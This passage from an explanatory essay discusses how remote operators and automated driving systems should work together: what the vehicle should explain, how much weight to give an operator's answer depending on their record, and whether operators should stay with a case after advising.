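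An operator who gives a vehicle advice can still be its partner. Fong and colleagues wrote that a robot often needs only some advice from a human, and argued in the same passage that robots should become partners instead of tools.

### What the vehicle should explain

If the operator is only an adviser, a clear question and good images may be enough. A design based on coordination would also show what the vehicle would do after each possible answer. The screen in Novi could have shown that the car would drive past the bus after a "No", so that the operator was approving an action as well as describing a scene.

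Klein and colleagues cite airline pilots who could not tell what their flight computers were doing, why, or what they would do next. In some incidents, the automation had compensated for a growing problem, such as ice on one wing, without alerting the crew, until it reached its limits and they had to take over unprepared. A remote driver can be similarly surprised if the ADS has had difficulty for several minutes before stopping. A short summary of what the ADS has already tried would help, particularly if the driver is about to repeat a failed manoeuvre.

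Explanations take time to read. In the invented control room with 70 operators and a load of 65, an extra three seconds on each 30-second answer would raise the load to 71.5, so the queue would keep growing. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide only enough information to support the joint work, because too much can be as harmful as too little. Longer explanations are best kept for requests where they could plausibly change the answer, such as one about a school bus rather than one about a dirty seat.

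### Whether it should learn how reliable an answer is

Teammates learn whose judgement to trust, and the robot that Fong, Thorpe and Baur designed in *Robot as Partner* does something similar. It stores information about each user's expertise and accuracy, and can either accept an answer at face value or weigh it against other evidence. Each question the robot asks also has a required level of expertise, a priority and an expiry time.

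An ADS could use the same idea to decide how much weight to give an operator's "No" about a school bus. Suppose, as before, that the bus's signals are on in 95% of such cases. The table shows how likely they are to be on after an operator answers "No".

| Who answered "No" | Chance that the signals are on |
|---|---|
| One operator who is right 95% of the time | 50% |
| One operator who is right 98% of the time | 28% |
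| One operator who is right 99.5% of the time | 9% |
| Two operators, each right 98% of the time, whose mistakes are unrelated | 0.8% |

An operator's record greatly affects how reliable their answer is, but even an excellent operator's "No" leaves too much doubt for the car to pass. Two ordinary operators who agree provide better evidence than one excellent operator, as long as the two operators' mistakes are unrelated.

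Each operator's reliability would also be hard to measure. Over 200 answers about school buses, an operator who is right 98% of the time would make about four mistakes, and one who is right 99.5% of the time would make about one. Chance could easily hide that difference, and an operator in a pool might take a long time to answer 200 such questions. Measuring the whole pool's reliability on each type of question would be more practical, and it would avoid giving each operator a trust score based on very few mistakes.

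Learning has another drawback. Fong and colleagues warn that a system whose behaviour varies with the user is harder to test, because engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure. Klein and colleagues add that people find adaptable software harder to predict. If an operator's "No" moves a car one day but not the next, the operator may start choosing answers for their expected effect. A fixed rule for each type of question, updated only in tested software releases, would keep most of the benefit of learning.

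### Whether an operator should follow a case to its end

An adviser can leave after answering, but under the agreement that Klein and colleagues describe, partners stay to repair misunderstandings and signal when they leave. This should be a firm requirement for remote driving, because if a remote driver releases the controls before the ADS has confirmed that it is driving, nobody may be in control of the vehicle.

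For remote assistance, the extra workload is easier to calculate. In the invented control room with 70 operators and a load of 50, watching every car for 30 seconds after each answer would double the load to 100, far more than the staff could handle. Watching one car in five would raise it only to 60. The company could manage that if it chose the cars well, starting with those that an operator's answer had sent somewhere the ADS would normally avoid.

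Software could also send later requests from the same incident to the same operator when that person is free. The operator would already know, for example, that a worker in an orange jacket is directing traffic, and would need less time to understand what had changed.

If operators do not stay to watch what a car does after they advise it, the company could show them short recordings during quiet periods, including some in which the ADS rejected their advice. Operators would learn from their own answers without making other vehicles wait, but they would see a car's mistake too late to stop it.
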